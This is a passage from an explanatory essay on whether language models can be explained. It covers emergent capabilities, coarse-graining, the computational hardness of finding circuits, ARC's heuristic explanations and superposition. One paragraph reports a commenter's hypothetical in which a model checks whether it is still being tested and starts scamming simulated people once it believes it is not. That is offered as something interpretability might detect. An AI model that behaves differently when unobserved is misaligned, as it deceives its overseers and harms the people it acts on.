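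*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason why both sides could be partly right. Researchers usually train one model of each size. Zhao and colleagues trained small models from hundreds of different random seeds, which set the starting weights. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes they fell into two groups, those that had largely learned to add the longer numbers and those that had not. The groups remained distinct under a smooth measure of error. As models grew, the share that succeeded rose gradually. Someone who trained a single model at each size would therefore see a sharp jump at the size where their models switched from failing to succeeding, and someone using another seed might see the jump at a different size or not at all.

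Training full-size language models hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues took a Qwen model with half a billion weights, reset its last attention layer and output layer, and retrained it 80 times on news text mixed with MMLU questions. With 5 percent MMLU questions, most of the retrained models did not even answer in the multiple-choice format. With 10 percent they split into two groups, and with more than 20 percent they all answered in the format. The split at 10 percent also appeared in a smooth measure. A version three times as large answered in the format every time at 10 percent.

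The addition experiment did show one abrupt change. No model with fewer than three layers succeeded, but some did at three layers and above. This threshold was well below the size at which most models succeeded, so the size at which an ability is reported to "emerge" may be a poor guide to the smallest model that could learn it.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied what happens inside a model when it gains an ability. They used the Pythia models, whose developers saved copies throughout training, in five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten random seeds for each size. In one task, the prompt gave a series of numbers and began to repeat it, and the model had to predict the next number. The probability of the correct token stayed very low, then rose sharply between one saved copy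 and the next. This jump came at different times for different seeds. It came earlier on average in larger models, and never came in some of the smaller ones.

At the time of the jump, attention heads that had spread their attention almost evenly began to focus on the previous token or the token to copy. These are essentially the pair of heads behind the "Ms Okafor" example. Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the version of the model saved just after the jump and imposed them on the version saved just before it. The earlier version could then do most of what the later one could. This ability has a mechanistic explanation even though it appeared suddenly, at an unpredictable time and under a smooth measure.

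The models were small and the tasks simple, and the jump happened during training, whereas Wei and colleagues compared finished models of different sizes. The saved copies were also mostly 1,000 training steps apart, so the change may have been gradual between them. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several smooth measures, including word length and vocabulary, shifted at the same time during training, which would be a strange coincidence if scoring were the cause.

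Other work makes the jumps easier to forecast. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes experiments with 25 sets of training data. Measures based on probability made MMLU and four other benchmarks over 80 percent predictable, using 0.01 percent of the computation that the full models needed. This is consistent with the finding that MMLU scores can jump, because a quantity that rises early and smoothly can help predict a sharp change later.

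Another argument is that the abilities were never separate. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reports that Lu and others attribute them to a mixture of in-context learning, memory and knowledge of language. That may well be right for many tasks, but it leaves in-context learning to be explained, and Olsson and colleagues found that this too improves abruptly during training. A fair test of any new claim would, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) advises, use a continuous score, vary the prompts, remove the worked examples, and look for something inside the model that changes before the visible jump. *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) still describes the suddenness as contested.

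### What would make a language model emergent?

David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell, who study complex systems at the Santa Fe Institute, think this dispute has little to do with emergence. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) says that emergence requires coarse-graining, which means replacing many detailed variables with a few. Those few must describe the system more briefly and still predict what it does, but nothing abrupt or surprising has to happen.

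Krakauer and colleagues use a fluid as their standard example. A molecular simulation has to track the position and momentum of every molecule, whereas fluid dynamics predicts the flow from bulk quantities such as mass and pressure. In their terms, these effective variables "screen off" the details, meaning that once you know the bulk quantities, facts about individual molecules add almost nothing to the prediction.

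They list five conditions and expect at least some of them to hold wherever the word applies.

| Condition | What would satisfy it | What they say about neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Adding parts produces a new internal organisation with a simpler description | One promising case, in which a language model's error dropped as it acquired an internal grasp of syntax |
| Criticality | A rapid change to a new organisation, like a phase transition in water | Jumps in test scores may come from the scoring, and don't show that anything inside has reorganised |
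| Compression | The system builds a compressed representation and uses it | A model trained on the board game Othello may do this |
| Novel bases | The system finds a small "alphabet" from which it can build the rest | Researchers know little about this in language models |
| Generalisation | What the system learned for one task works on different ones | Some evidence, though several claimed abilities later proved fragile |

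The Othello case shows what Krakauer and colleagues are looking for. Researchers trained a Transformer on nothing but lists of legal moves and found that it had formed an internal representation of the board. A board position is a coarse-graining of the game so far, because many different sequences of moves lead to the same position and the same legal moves. But another group concluded that the network's internal model was a large "bag of heuristics", which would make it much less compact than it first seemed. Krakauer and colleagues also doubt that the network relies on its representation of the board to choose moves. They are not quite consistent, since they first call the representation causally relevant and then say the evidence for its causal role is weak.

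Krakauer and colleagues are cautious about inferring emergence from a language model's outward performance because of where the model's structure comes from. In a gas, complicated patterns arise from interactions between simple, similar molecules, which they call "knowledge-out" emergence. Brains, economies and language models are "knowledge-in" systems, which absorb structure from a complicated environment. Training adjusts each of a language model's weights individually, and the model might perform well just because its developers fed it an enormous amount of structured text. In the extreme case, its internals would match the world detail by detail, with no coarse-graining. Emergence is still possible in knowledge-in systems, and Krakauer and colleagues include flocks of birds among their examples, but establishing it requires examining the system's internals.

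They judge the evidence for emergent capabilities in language models to be provocative but "incomplete". Models have become much more capable since they wrote, but better scores alone would not change that judgement, because it depends on what researchers find inside the models.

### Capability and intelligence

Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish emergent capability from emergent intelligence. A system has an emergent capability when a new internal organisation lets it perform some task. Emergent intelligence is the use of coarse-grained descriptions to solve a wide range of problems with little effort, often by analogy. They associate capability with Anderson's phrase "more is different" and intelligence with "less is more". For example, physicists have applied one compact idea, the inverse-square law, to gravity, electric charge and sound. A calculator is highly capable, but it can't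 adapt its method for one function to another.

They think language models have emergent capabilities at best, and that emergent intelligence remains unproven. They cite Anthropic's finding that even simple responses involve massively complex mechanisms. A system that reused a few ideas everywhere should have a much shorter explanation than one that used a separate trick for every task.

Krakauer and colleagues' evidence about people is less decisive. In one experiment, monkeys and humans learned associations between symbols by trial and error, and both developed a particular arrangement of activity in the hippocampus. Humans could also develop it within minutes of being told the rule. Krakauer and colleagues say that nobody has demonstrated this kind of change by instruction in a language model. Yet a prompt can set a model to a new task at once without changing its weights, and the function-vector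 heads that Yin and Steinhardt studied carry a representation of which task it is. This may not be the kind of reorganisation Krakauer and colleagues mean, but it is similar enough that they should explain the difference.

### From "emergent" to "inexplicable"

Emergent properties can sometimes be explained. Temperature and pressure belong to a gas as a whole and to none of its molecules, and physicists explain them very well. If you halve the volume of a gas and keep its temperature fixed, its pressure roughly doubles, because molecules hit each part of the wall about twice as often. This explanation uses averages and doesn't need the path of any particular molecule. It is a counterexample to the argument that nobody can explain the emergent properties of language models because nobody can derive emergent properties from the parts.

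So a property can be very hard to derive from the parts one at a time but easy to explain with the right variables. On Krakauer and colleagues' definition, showing that a model's ability is emergent even requires most of an explanation, because a researcher has to find a few internal variables that predict the ability. *What is emergence, after all?* (2025) also objects to treating emergence as mystical, and recommends tying the term to measurable quantities.

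The hard part is finding variables that work, and there is an exact test for them. Carroll and Parola (2024), in *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean*, compare two ways of predicting a system's large-scale state. You can let the detailed system take a step and then coarse-grain the result, or you can coarse-grain first and then apply a large-scale law. The large-scale theory is a good one if both routes end in the same place:

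Φ(*E*ₘᵢ꜀ᵣₒ(*a*)) = *E*ₘₐ꜀ᵣₒ(Φ(*a*))

Here *a* is the detailed state, Φ is the coarse-graining, and the two *E*s are the laws for how each description changes over time. In practice the match may be approximate and may hold only under certain conditions.

A system as simple as a row of black and white cells can pass or fail the test. In *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld use a rule under which a cell is black at the next step only if it and both its neighbours are black now. If we group the cells in pairs and call a pair black only if both its cells are black, then after two steps a pair is black exactly when it and both neighbouring pairs were black at the start. The pairs follow a law of their own, in this case the original rule, so we can predict them without tracking the individual cells.

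A pair could instead count as black if at least one of its cells is black. Three neighbouring pairs that are white-black, black-black and black-black would then all count as black, and the middle pair still would after two steps. Three pairs that are each black-white would also all count as black, but after one step all their cells are white. The same large-scale state leads to two different outcomes, so no law exists for pairs defined this way, even though only the choice of variables has changed.

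In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse-grainings that work even for some computationally irreducible systems, whose detailed future can be worked out only by simulating every step. They report that at least one of these systems can carry out any computation that a computer can. So some of a system's large-scale behaviour can be easy to predict even when its details are unpredictable in Bedau's sense.

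### When good variables are missing or hard to find

None of this guarantees that language models have such variables. Carroll and Parola point out that discarding information about a system usually ruins prediction, so the cases where it doesn't are special. Israeli and Goldenfeld argue that a coarse-graining of their rows of cells almost certainly exists at a large enough scale, but those cells all follow the same rule, while training gives each weight in a network its own value. A description can also be so coarse that it omits what people wanted to know. We can reliably predict that a model will reply in grammatical English, but that doesn't help a hospital that wants to know which patients it will tell to lie down in a dark room.

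Carroll and Parola also describe "incompressible emergence", in which the large-scale law works but the procedure for deriving its variables from the details is extremely complicated. For example, "how urgent the symptoms seem" might predict a model's medical advice well, even if the instructions for computing it from the activations were nearly as long as a description of the network. Researchers would then have a useful explanation of the advice but no practical way to connect it to the weights.

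Even where good variables exist, people can take a long time to find them. Superconductors carry electric current without resistance, and Anderson notes that physicists had all the fundamental laws they needed to explain this for 30 years before anyone did. The broken symmetry involved was of an unexpected kind and very hard to visualise. The present lack of a general account of language models is therefore weak evidence that none exists. But superconductivity is a simple effect that physicists could reproduce in many materials, and researchers don't yet know whether the regularities they want to explain in language models are that uniform.

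## Can a system this large have an explanation short enough to use?

Even if a few high-level variables predict what a language model will do, the explanation might be too long for anyone to use, or it might take researchers too long to find. Several arguments conclude that this is inevitable, however good the tools become. These arguments are stronger against explaining everything about a model than against explaining particular things about it.

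### Compression and edge cases

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue from the size of models in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. A model's weights hold its abilities, and a leading model's weights fill terabytes.
2. People can only work with a short explanation, of perhaps a paragraph or a kilobyte.
3. If a paragraph captured what the model does, developers could presumably build a far smaller model that did the same.
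4. A short explanation must therefore leave things out, and it will leave out the edge cases, the unusual inputs that no simple rule covers.
5. Risks often arise in edge cases, so a short explanation fails where safety most depends on it.

The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said in 2018 that if simple rules were enough to tell whether an image contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved ages ago.

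The weak step in Hendrycks and Hiscott's reasoning is the one from a short explanation to a smaller model. A few sentences about induction heads explain why a model writes "Okafor" after "Ms" in a text it has never seen, but nobody could build a chatbot from those sentences, because an explanation of one behaviour doesn't have to reproduce all the others. Their reasoning does count against the possibility of a paragraph that would let someone predict everything a model does, and so against the most ambitious hopes for explaining whole systems.

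Some single decisions may have no short explanation. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe a driver who can't say why she chose one parking spot over the one beside it, because countless small influences tipped the choice. That seems right, though she could probably say why she parked near the entrance. The length of an explanation depends on the question, and regularities tend to have shorter explanations than near-ties.

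The point about edge cases is more serious, and Hendrycks and Hiscott have evidence for it. In 2021, researchers found a convincing pattern in the sentences that most activated a neuron in BERT, an early language model. The pattern vanished when they used a different dataset. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, that seemed to carry out one task. Those parts did the task less well when the researchers slightly changed its format. In both cases, a short description fitted the examples it was based on but did not hold as well for others.

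An individual exception can be described briefly. "DeepSeek-V4-Flash answers this lifeboat question in Russian" fits in one line. But there may be very many such exceptions, and nobody knows which ones are missing. Hendrycks and Hiscott propose representation engineering, which studies patterns of activity across many neurons. It may well work better, but it discards more detail than circuits do, so their objection about edge cases applies to it as well.

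### Most functions have no short description

A theorem about data compression seems to strengthen the case. There are 2ⁿ files of *n* bits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ descriptions that are more than ten bits shorter. So in any description language, over 99.9 percent of files can't be shortened by more than ten bits. The same holds for functions. A function that answers yes or no for every 20-bit string has 1,048,576 answers, and for nearly all such functions the shortest description is about as long as the full list of answers.

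But nobody could learn a typical function from examples. Its answers are like coin flips, so someone who had seen half of them would do no better than chance at guessing the rest. Language models do much better than chance on text they have never seen, so the functions they have learned are not typical.

Neural networks tend to compute simple functions even before training. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2019) set the weights of a small network at random many times and recorded which function of seven yes-or-no inputs it computed each time. Simple functions appeared far more often than they would have if all 2¹²⁸ possible functions were equally likely.

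This reply shows less than it may seem to. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible prompts of just ten tokens, so GPT-3's 2.8 trillion bits of weights are already a tiny description of how it responds to them. We can't tell from the counting argument whether those bits could be compressed much further. Some of them surely couldn't, because a model stores many arbitrary facts. No rule generates people's dates of birth, so an explanation that let a reader predict which dates a model gets right would have to list them. An explanation of how the model looks up a date could still be short.

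### Is running a model the only way to predict it?

*The limited upside of interpretability*, a forum post from 2022, argues from computational irreducibility:

1. For some systems, no simplified model can predict the detailed future, and one has to let the system run.
2. Ecosystems, brains and other biological systems are often like this when they interact with their surroundings.
3. A very capable AI acting in the world would probably share the features that make them so.
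4. The most efficient way to predict such an AI's behaviour in an environment is therefore to run it there, and studying its circuits offers no shortcut.

Nobody disputes that irreducible systems exist, but the claim that AI systems are among them rests on an analogy with ecosystems. The post quotes the ecologist Brian Beckage and others, who say ecosystems are unpredictable because it is hard to know in advance which features of a habitat will matter, because ecological communities are complex, and because they can enter entirely new states. An AI working among people plausibly faces something similar, but the analogy doesn't show that it does.

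A model can also carry out an irreducible task without being irreducible itself. Suppose a user asks a model to work through the Game of Life from the R-pentomino, one step at a time. There is no known shortcut, but if the model follows the rules correctly, a ten-line program can go through the same steps with a tiny fraction of the computation. "The model applies the rules of the Game of Life correctly" would then be an excellent explanation of what it writes.

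The post concedes that coarse-grained models can make reliable, if limited, predictions about irreducible systems, as Israeli and Goldenfeld's do. Ecologists can roughly predict a forest's overall composition, though not which species of tree will fill a particular gap. Fisher's principle is a short argument that explains why most sexually reproducing species have about as many males as females. The post treats such successes as rare and narrow, and recommends simple safety plans that rely on coarse predictions, such as plans to limit what an AI can do.

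A commenter named Erik replied that this leaves room for interpretability, because details inside a model can support coarse predictions about it. Someone who knew roughly how AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess and Go program, searches and which positions it values could predict that it would win, even though no one can predict its moves without running it. Erik also imagined researchers finding a calculation that seems to check whether the model is still in a test environment. If changing the result made the model start to scam simulated people, they would have learned something important without predicting any of its sentences. He called this example unrealistically optimistic, but irreducibility does not rule it out.

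Irreducibility is also a claim about prediction, and explanation can come afterwards. Beckage and colleagues note that people can often analyse and explain an ecosystem's behaviour in hindsight. An investigator may likewise be able to find out why a model gave one patient dangerous advice, even if nobody could have foreseen it.

### How hard is it to find a circuit?

A short explanation could still be impractical to find. Ten neurons out of 1,000 might account for a model's output, but there are about 2.6 × 10²³ possible sets of ten. A computer that tested a billion sets every second would need about eight million years to test them all. A more efficient search might avoid most of that work, if one exists.

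Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems of this kind. The class NP contains problems whose solutions are easy to check, whether or not they are easy to find. Lance Fortnow's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group is easy, but nobody knows how to find one significantly faster than by trying every group. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP.

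In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) apply this theory to the search for circuits. They study multi-layer perceptrons, networks made only of layers of neurons. Transformers contain such networks, so the results bear on the search for neuron-level circuits in language models. Their basic question is whether a network contains a circuit of at most *u* neurons that still gives the whole network's output when every other neuron is switched off.

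That problem is NP-complete for a single input. If the circuit has to match the network on every possible input, even checking a proposed circuit is difficult, and the problem is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class one level above NP. This makes it harder than the single-input version, provided that a conjecture slightly stronger than P ≠ NP is true. Adolfi and colleagues think the difference partly explains why a circuit can look faithful on a test dataset and fail elsewhere.

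They then looked for ways round the problem. An NP-hard problem can be manageable if its difficulty depends on something that stays small in practice, such as the number of layers. But the search stays hard when the network is shallow, and even when both the depth and the size of the circuit are small (technically, it is W[1]-hard). Accepting a circuit close to the smallest doesn't help either, nor does using randomness or allowing the algorithm to be wrong in a few cases.

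| Question about a network | Worst-case difficulty | What the claim "no fast method exists" assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Which neurons respond strongly to every example in one set and to none in another? | A fast method exists | – |
| Which circuit reproduces one output, and which neuron in it is essential? | A fast method exists | – |
| Is there a circuit of at most *u* neurons that reproduces one output? | NP-complete | P ≠ NP |
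| Is there one that matches the network on every input? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | P ≠ NP |
| Is there a small circuit for one output in a shallow network? | W[1]-hard | FPT ≠ W[1] (explained below) |

The second row describes what Adolfi and colleagues call a quasi-minimal circuit, which is quick to find. If we switch the neurons off one after another, the output is right at the start and wrong once everything is off, so at some step it must go wrong. The circuit just before that step works, and the neuron switched off at that step is essential to it, but the other neurons in the circuit may be useless. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that popular search methods, which remove one part at a time and leave it out if the output barely changes, find circuits of this kind. That would explain why the results are often interesting, but larger than necessary and unreliable on new inputs.

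Similar results hold for explanations that don't refer to a network's internals. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020), Barceló, Monet and colleagues analyse the problem of finding the fewest facts about an input that settle the decision whatever the other facts are. For a loan refusal, these might be the applicant's income and debts. Finding them is tractable for a simple linear model, NP-complete for a decision tree, and harder still for a multi-layer perceptron. This order is surprising because people usually consider decision trees easy to explain. Adolfi and colleagues proved that the problem remains hard for networks with a single hidden layer.

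### Worst cases and trained networks

All these results concern the worst case. If P ≠ NP, every algorithm that always finds the smallest circuit is slow on some networks, but those could be networks that no training process would produce. Hardness proofs typically construct them by encoding a known hard problem in the weights, so that a fast circuit finder would solve that problem too.

The satisfiability problem, or SAT, is the best-known NP-complete problem and shows how much this can matter. It is the problem of finding values for a set of true-or-false variables that make a logical formula true. No one has found a polynomial-time algorithm for it, yet engineers routinely use SAT solvers on large industrial formulas. As Fortnow says, solvers and neural networks could work fine on the problems people care about even if P ≠ NP. Adolfi and colleagues point out that researchers could translate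 the one-input circuit problem into SAT and use these solvers, though this doesn't work for the every-input version.

They accept that trained networks might have internal structure that makes the search easy, but say the evidence so far is against it, because existing methods find inconsistent and unfaithful circuits. That evidence is weaker than they suggest, because a method can fail when the search is hard, when the method is poor, or when the network has no small circuit for the task. Their result about algorithms that are wrong in only a few cases doesn't settle the matter either, because it counts errors over all possible networks, and trained networks may be a tiny fraction of those.

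Practical methods avoid the hard problem by giving weaker guarantees. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) describes CircuitLasso, which estimates the connections between neurons statistically. The computation it needs grows roughly with the square of the number of places in the network that it examines. Given Adolfi and colleagues' results, this means CircuitLasso can't always return the smallest circuit that performs the task unless P = NP.

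### What the hardness results assume after October 2026

Claims that a problem has no fast algorithm nearly always depend on an unproved assumption, and one of the most widely used has turned out to be false. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, or ETH, said that any algorithm for 3-SAT, a restricted form of SAT, needs time that grows like 2ᶜⁿ, where *n* is the number of variables and *c* is some constant above zero. In October 2026 an OpenAI model found an algorithm whose time grows like

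2^(*O*(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*))

apart from a polynomial factor. The *O* hides a constant. As *n* grows, log log *n* / √log *n* shrinks towards zero, so the exponent eventually falls below *cn* for every positive *c*. Fortnow explains the consequences in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

Adolfi and colleagues state their results in terms of NP and W[1], not ETH. Their claim that circuit-finding is intractable depends on P ≠ NP, which is unproven, though Fortnow firmly believes it. The results on randomised algorithms also depend on the common belief that randomness can't make such problems easy. However, P ≠ NP would rule out only polynomial-time algorithms. An algorithm that takes *n* to the power log₂ *n* steps could still exist, but with 1,000 neurons it would need about 10³⁰ steps.

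The results for shallow networks and small circuits have lost some support. They assume that W[1] is larger than FPT, the class of problems whose difficulty can be confined to a small quantity such as depth. ETH would have guaranteed this, because it implied that finding *k* mutual friends among *n* people can't be done much faster than by trying every group of *k*. Fortnow lists this among the results that depended on ETH and notes that a hypothesis can fail without its consequences being false. The main reason left to believe FPT ≠ W[1] is that nobody has found a fast algorithm.

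None of this makes circuits easier to find today. The new algorithm doesn't speed up several other NP problems, such as the travelling salesman problem, because translating them into 3-SAT creates too many extra variables. The same could easily be true of circuit-finding. The algorithm is also useless at any realistic size. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that it does an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which covers anything that fits in a computer's memory. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version of it will ever beat the standard method in practical SAT solvers.

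### Proof length as a measure of understanding

Some researchers use the length of an explanation to measure understanding. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained small Transformers to pick the largest of a few numbers, then proved lower limits on their accuracy. Running the model on every possible input proves such a limit by giving the exact accuracy. This requires no understanding of the model, but the number of cases grows exponentially with the length of the list. Four numbers between 0 and 63 give about 16.8 million cases.

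Someone who knows how the model works can skip most of these cases. If an attention head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to, a proof can check those two facts about the weights instead of checking every list. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies and tried them on 151 models. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and a more faithful account of the mechanism gave a tighter limit. This answers the compression argument on a small scale, since each proof shows exactly how much tightness is lost by keeping it short. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which compares methods of explanation by standards from the philosophy of science, describes compact proofs as promising.

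The main obstacle was noise, the many small irregularities in a network that play no part in the mechanism. A proof has to allow for all of them pushing in the same direction. If 10,000 parts each contribute an error of size 1, it has to allow for a total error of 10,000. But if the errors are independent and as likely to be positive as negative, the total will typically be about 100. A proof about a large network could therefore be valid and establish almost nothing.

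### Heuristic explanations

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, tries to avoid this problem by giving up certainty. A heuristic explanation uses a network's weights to estimate what it will probably do, assuming that quantities are independent unless the explanation gives a reason they aren't. In the example of the 10,000 errors, the estimated total would be about 100, and it would change if someone pointed out that the errors were related. This approach is closer to the way a physicist reasons about a gas than to a mathematical proof.

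We need a standard for when such an argument is good enough. In *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024), ARC's Jacob Hilton proposes choosing the explanation with the lowest total surprise, measured in bits. The total adds how surprising the explanation itself is to how surprising the behaviour remains once you accept the explanation.

In an invented example, a circuit of logic gates takes ten bits as input and outputs 0 for all 1,024 possible inputs. If each output were a coin flip, this would be 1,024 bits of surprise. But the last gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, and one of its inputs is always the opposite of the other, so the output must be 0. Knowing this, the only surprise left is that the second input comes from the gate that reverses the first. If it could have come from any of 100 gates, the chance of this was one in 100, and the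 total surprise drops from 1,024 bits to 6.6. This measure of surprise resembles description length, which Holtzman and colleagues use to judge behaviours, but it rewards reasons found in the network's structure rather than rules that merely fit its outputs.

ARC's hopes depend on such reasons existing. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has suggested that when an outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. Eric Neyman of ARC made this idea precise in *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025). He considers a reversible circuit that turns 3*n* bits into 3*n* bits, in which no input ending in *n* zeros gives an output ending in *n* zeros. If *n* = 10, over a million inputs end in ten zeros, and in a random circuit each has about a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that does too. The probability that none of them does is less than 1 in 10⁴⁰⁰.

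Neyman conjectures that there is a fast procedure for checking explanations. Every circuit with this strange feature would have a reasonably short explanation that passes the check, but at least 99 percent of random circuits would have no explanation that passes. The explanation would only need to give evidence that can't be given for most random circuits, not prove that the circuit has the feature.

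The conjecture is hard to refute because doing so would settle P versus NP. If every true statement of the form "no input does this" had a short proof, the proof could serve as the explanation and the conjecture would be true. A refutation would therefore show that some of these statements have no short proofs, which would imply that P does not equal NP. But even if the conjecture is true, it guarantees only that explanations exist. It doesn't provide a way to find them, and a trained network's behaviour is seldom as extreme as a coincidence of one in 10⁴⁰⁰.

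ARC's experiments also test the claim that running a model is the best way to predict it. Someone has to sample about 300,000 answers to be 95 percent sure of seeing a fault that occurs once in 100,000. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2025) used small Transformers to test ways of estimating the chance of outputs too rare to find by sampling. One group of methods searched for inputs likely to produce the rare output, then corrected the estimate to account for the search. Another extrapolated from the model's internal numbers on ordinary inputs. Both groups did better than plain sampling, but the search methods, which involve running the model on chosen inputs, did best.

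Later in 2025, Neyman reported that ARC had reorganised its work around the goal of estimating a network's average output from its weights at least as accurately as sampling could with the same amount of computation. Success would refute the claim that there is no shortcut, at least for averages.

Progress on trained networks has been slow. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) presents a collection of tiny networks trained on simple tasks, such as finding the second-largest number in a list. The largest one that ARC believed it more or less fully understood had 32 weights. Its researchers worked hard to understand one with 432 weights and failed. GPT-3 has about 400 million times as many weights as that network. ARC's standard for understanding a network is far stricter than that of most interpretability researchers, and a very small network may be unusually tangled because every weight has to serve several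 functions. Still, this failure is better evidence for pessimism than any of the arguments from principle, because capable researchers failed to explain even a very small network.

### Theories too large for a person

The compression argument depends on the assumption that the reader of an explanation is a person with limited memory. Linehan drops this assumption in *Billion-Parameter Theories* (2026). He argues that physics succeeded with short equations because it dealt with systems that allow them, and that a theory of an economy or a climate will always be vast. In his view, a language model is already a theory of human language use, because it is far smaller than what it represents and people can use it to make predictions and explore what would happen under other conditions. Only the architecture that learns such theories might be compact and universal.

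A model could be a theory of language even if nobody had a theory of the model. If a large object that predicts well were enough, a copy of the weights would be a theory of the model too, which is the degenerate case that Holtzman and colleagues wanted to exclude. The architecture is compact and researchers already have it in full, but a hospital can't use it to work out which patients will get bad advice.

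The idea is more useful if machines read the explanation. An explanation with a million parts could be worth having if a program could use it to answer questions about a model with less computation than running the model, or to find faults that sampling would miss. People could trust it without reading it if a simple program could check it. Mathematicians now do this routinely. OpenAI's refutation of ETH came with a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and Fortnow considered it safe to assume that ETH was false although he had not verified the proof. People can also shorten long arguments once they know the arguments work. Within days of the refutation, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted versions of the proof that aimed for simplicity instead of the best bounds.

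But ETH can be stated exactly in one line, so everyone knew what the proof had to establish. Nobody can yet write "this model gives sound medical advice" in a form that Lean could check.

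## Can a network be divided into parts that each mean something?

Researchers could explain the curve detector in a few sentences because each of its parts had a short description, such as "detects lines". Bottom-up explanation starts from a network's neurons and circuits and works towards its behaviour, so it depends on finding parts like these. Chris Olah compares a trained network to a compiled computer program, which a machine can run but people can't easily read. The weights are the program, the activations are the contents of memory, and the neurons, or combinations of neurons, are the variables. To turn a compiled program back into readable code, an engineer has to work out what each variable stands for.

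If every neuron stood for a simple concept, a researcher could work out the network's procedure from the connections between neurons. The forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that this becomes much harder when the best description of a neuron is a list of unrelated things. Suppose a neuron that responds to five unrelated things increases the activation of another that also responds to five. The connection between them has 25 possible meanings, and a chain of four such neurons has 625.

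### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes an ideal image network in which each neuron responds to only one kind of thing in a picture. Real networks are very different because they contain neurons that respond to several unrelated things, which researchers call polysemantic neurons. A well-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

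Language models seemed to be full of neurons that respond to unrelated kinds of text. *DUNE* (2026) gives examples from a small Gemma model, including one neuron that responds to both code for styling web pages and conversational prose, and another that responds to both mathematical notation and everyday prose. On an automated test of how well a description fits a neuron, the web-styling neuron scored 0.64 and the mathematics neuron 0.93, so a high score doesn't guarantee that a neuron has a single meaning.

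In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata now disputes the usual reading of this evidence, but recalls how bad the results looked in 2023. Anthropic's researchers rated the neurons of a small one-layer language model on a scale that went up to 14. The median neuron got 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. A project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

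Combinations of neurons sometimes gave better explanations than individual neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares neurons with principal components, the combinations of neurons along which a network's activity varies most. In AlexNet, another early image network, explanations based on principal components were more complete and easier for people to understand.

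### Storing more features than there are neurons

Elhage and colleagues explained polysemantic neurons with the superposition hypothesis, according to which networks store more features than they have neurons by overlapping unrelated features. A feature is a property of the input or task that the network represents internally.

In the simplest case, a network can use a single number to record whether a text mentions knitting and whether it mentions volcanoes. The number is 1 for knitting, −1 for volcanoes and 0 for neither. This works unless a text mentions both, in which case the two values cancel out and the result is 0, the same as for a text that mentions neither.

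If each topic independently appears in 1 percent of texts, both appear in one text in 10,000, so the network misses an average of 0.0002 topics per text. If it used the number for knitting alone, it would miss volcanoes every time they appeared, an average of 0.01 topics per text, or 50 times as many. The advantage of overlapping shrinks as the topics become more common, and at 50 percent the two methods miss equally many. Overlapping therefore helps with rare features, and most things people write about are rare.

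A list of *n* activations is a point in *n*-dimensional space, and under the superposition hypothesis each feature is a direction in that space. Only *n* directions can be exactly perpendicular to one another, but when *n* is large, many more can be nearly perpendicular, so the features they represent interfere only slightly. Each neuron then takes part in many features, and each feature involves many neurons. Which features share a neuron depends mostly on what happened to fit, so studying a neuron on its own reveals very little.

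Polysemantic neurons do not prove that a network uses superposition. A network with as many features as neurons could also have them, if the directions of its features don't line up with individual neurons. An essay in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread treats this case as trivial, because rotating the space would line up each feature with one neuron. Rotation can't do this under superposition, because there are more features than dimensions.

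### How a sparse autoencoder works

If the meaningful parts are overlapping directions, researchers first have to find them. To do this, they train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites the first network's activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary.

Let *x* be the list of activations at one point in the model. The autoencoder computes a much longer list *f*, with one entry for each feature in the dictionary, and then uses *f* to produce *x̂*, a reconstruction of *x*:

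*f* = max(0, *W*₁*x* + *b*₁)

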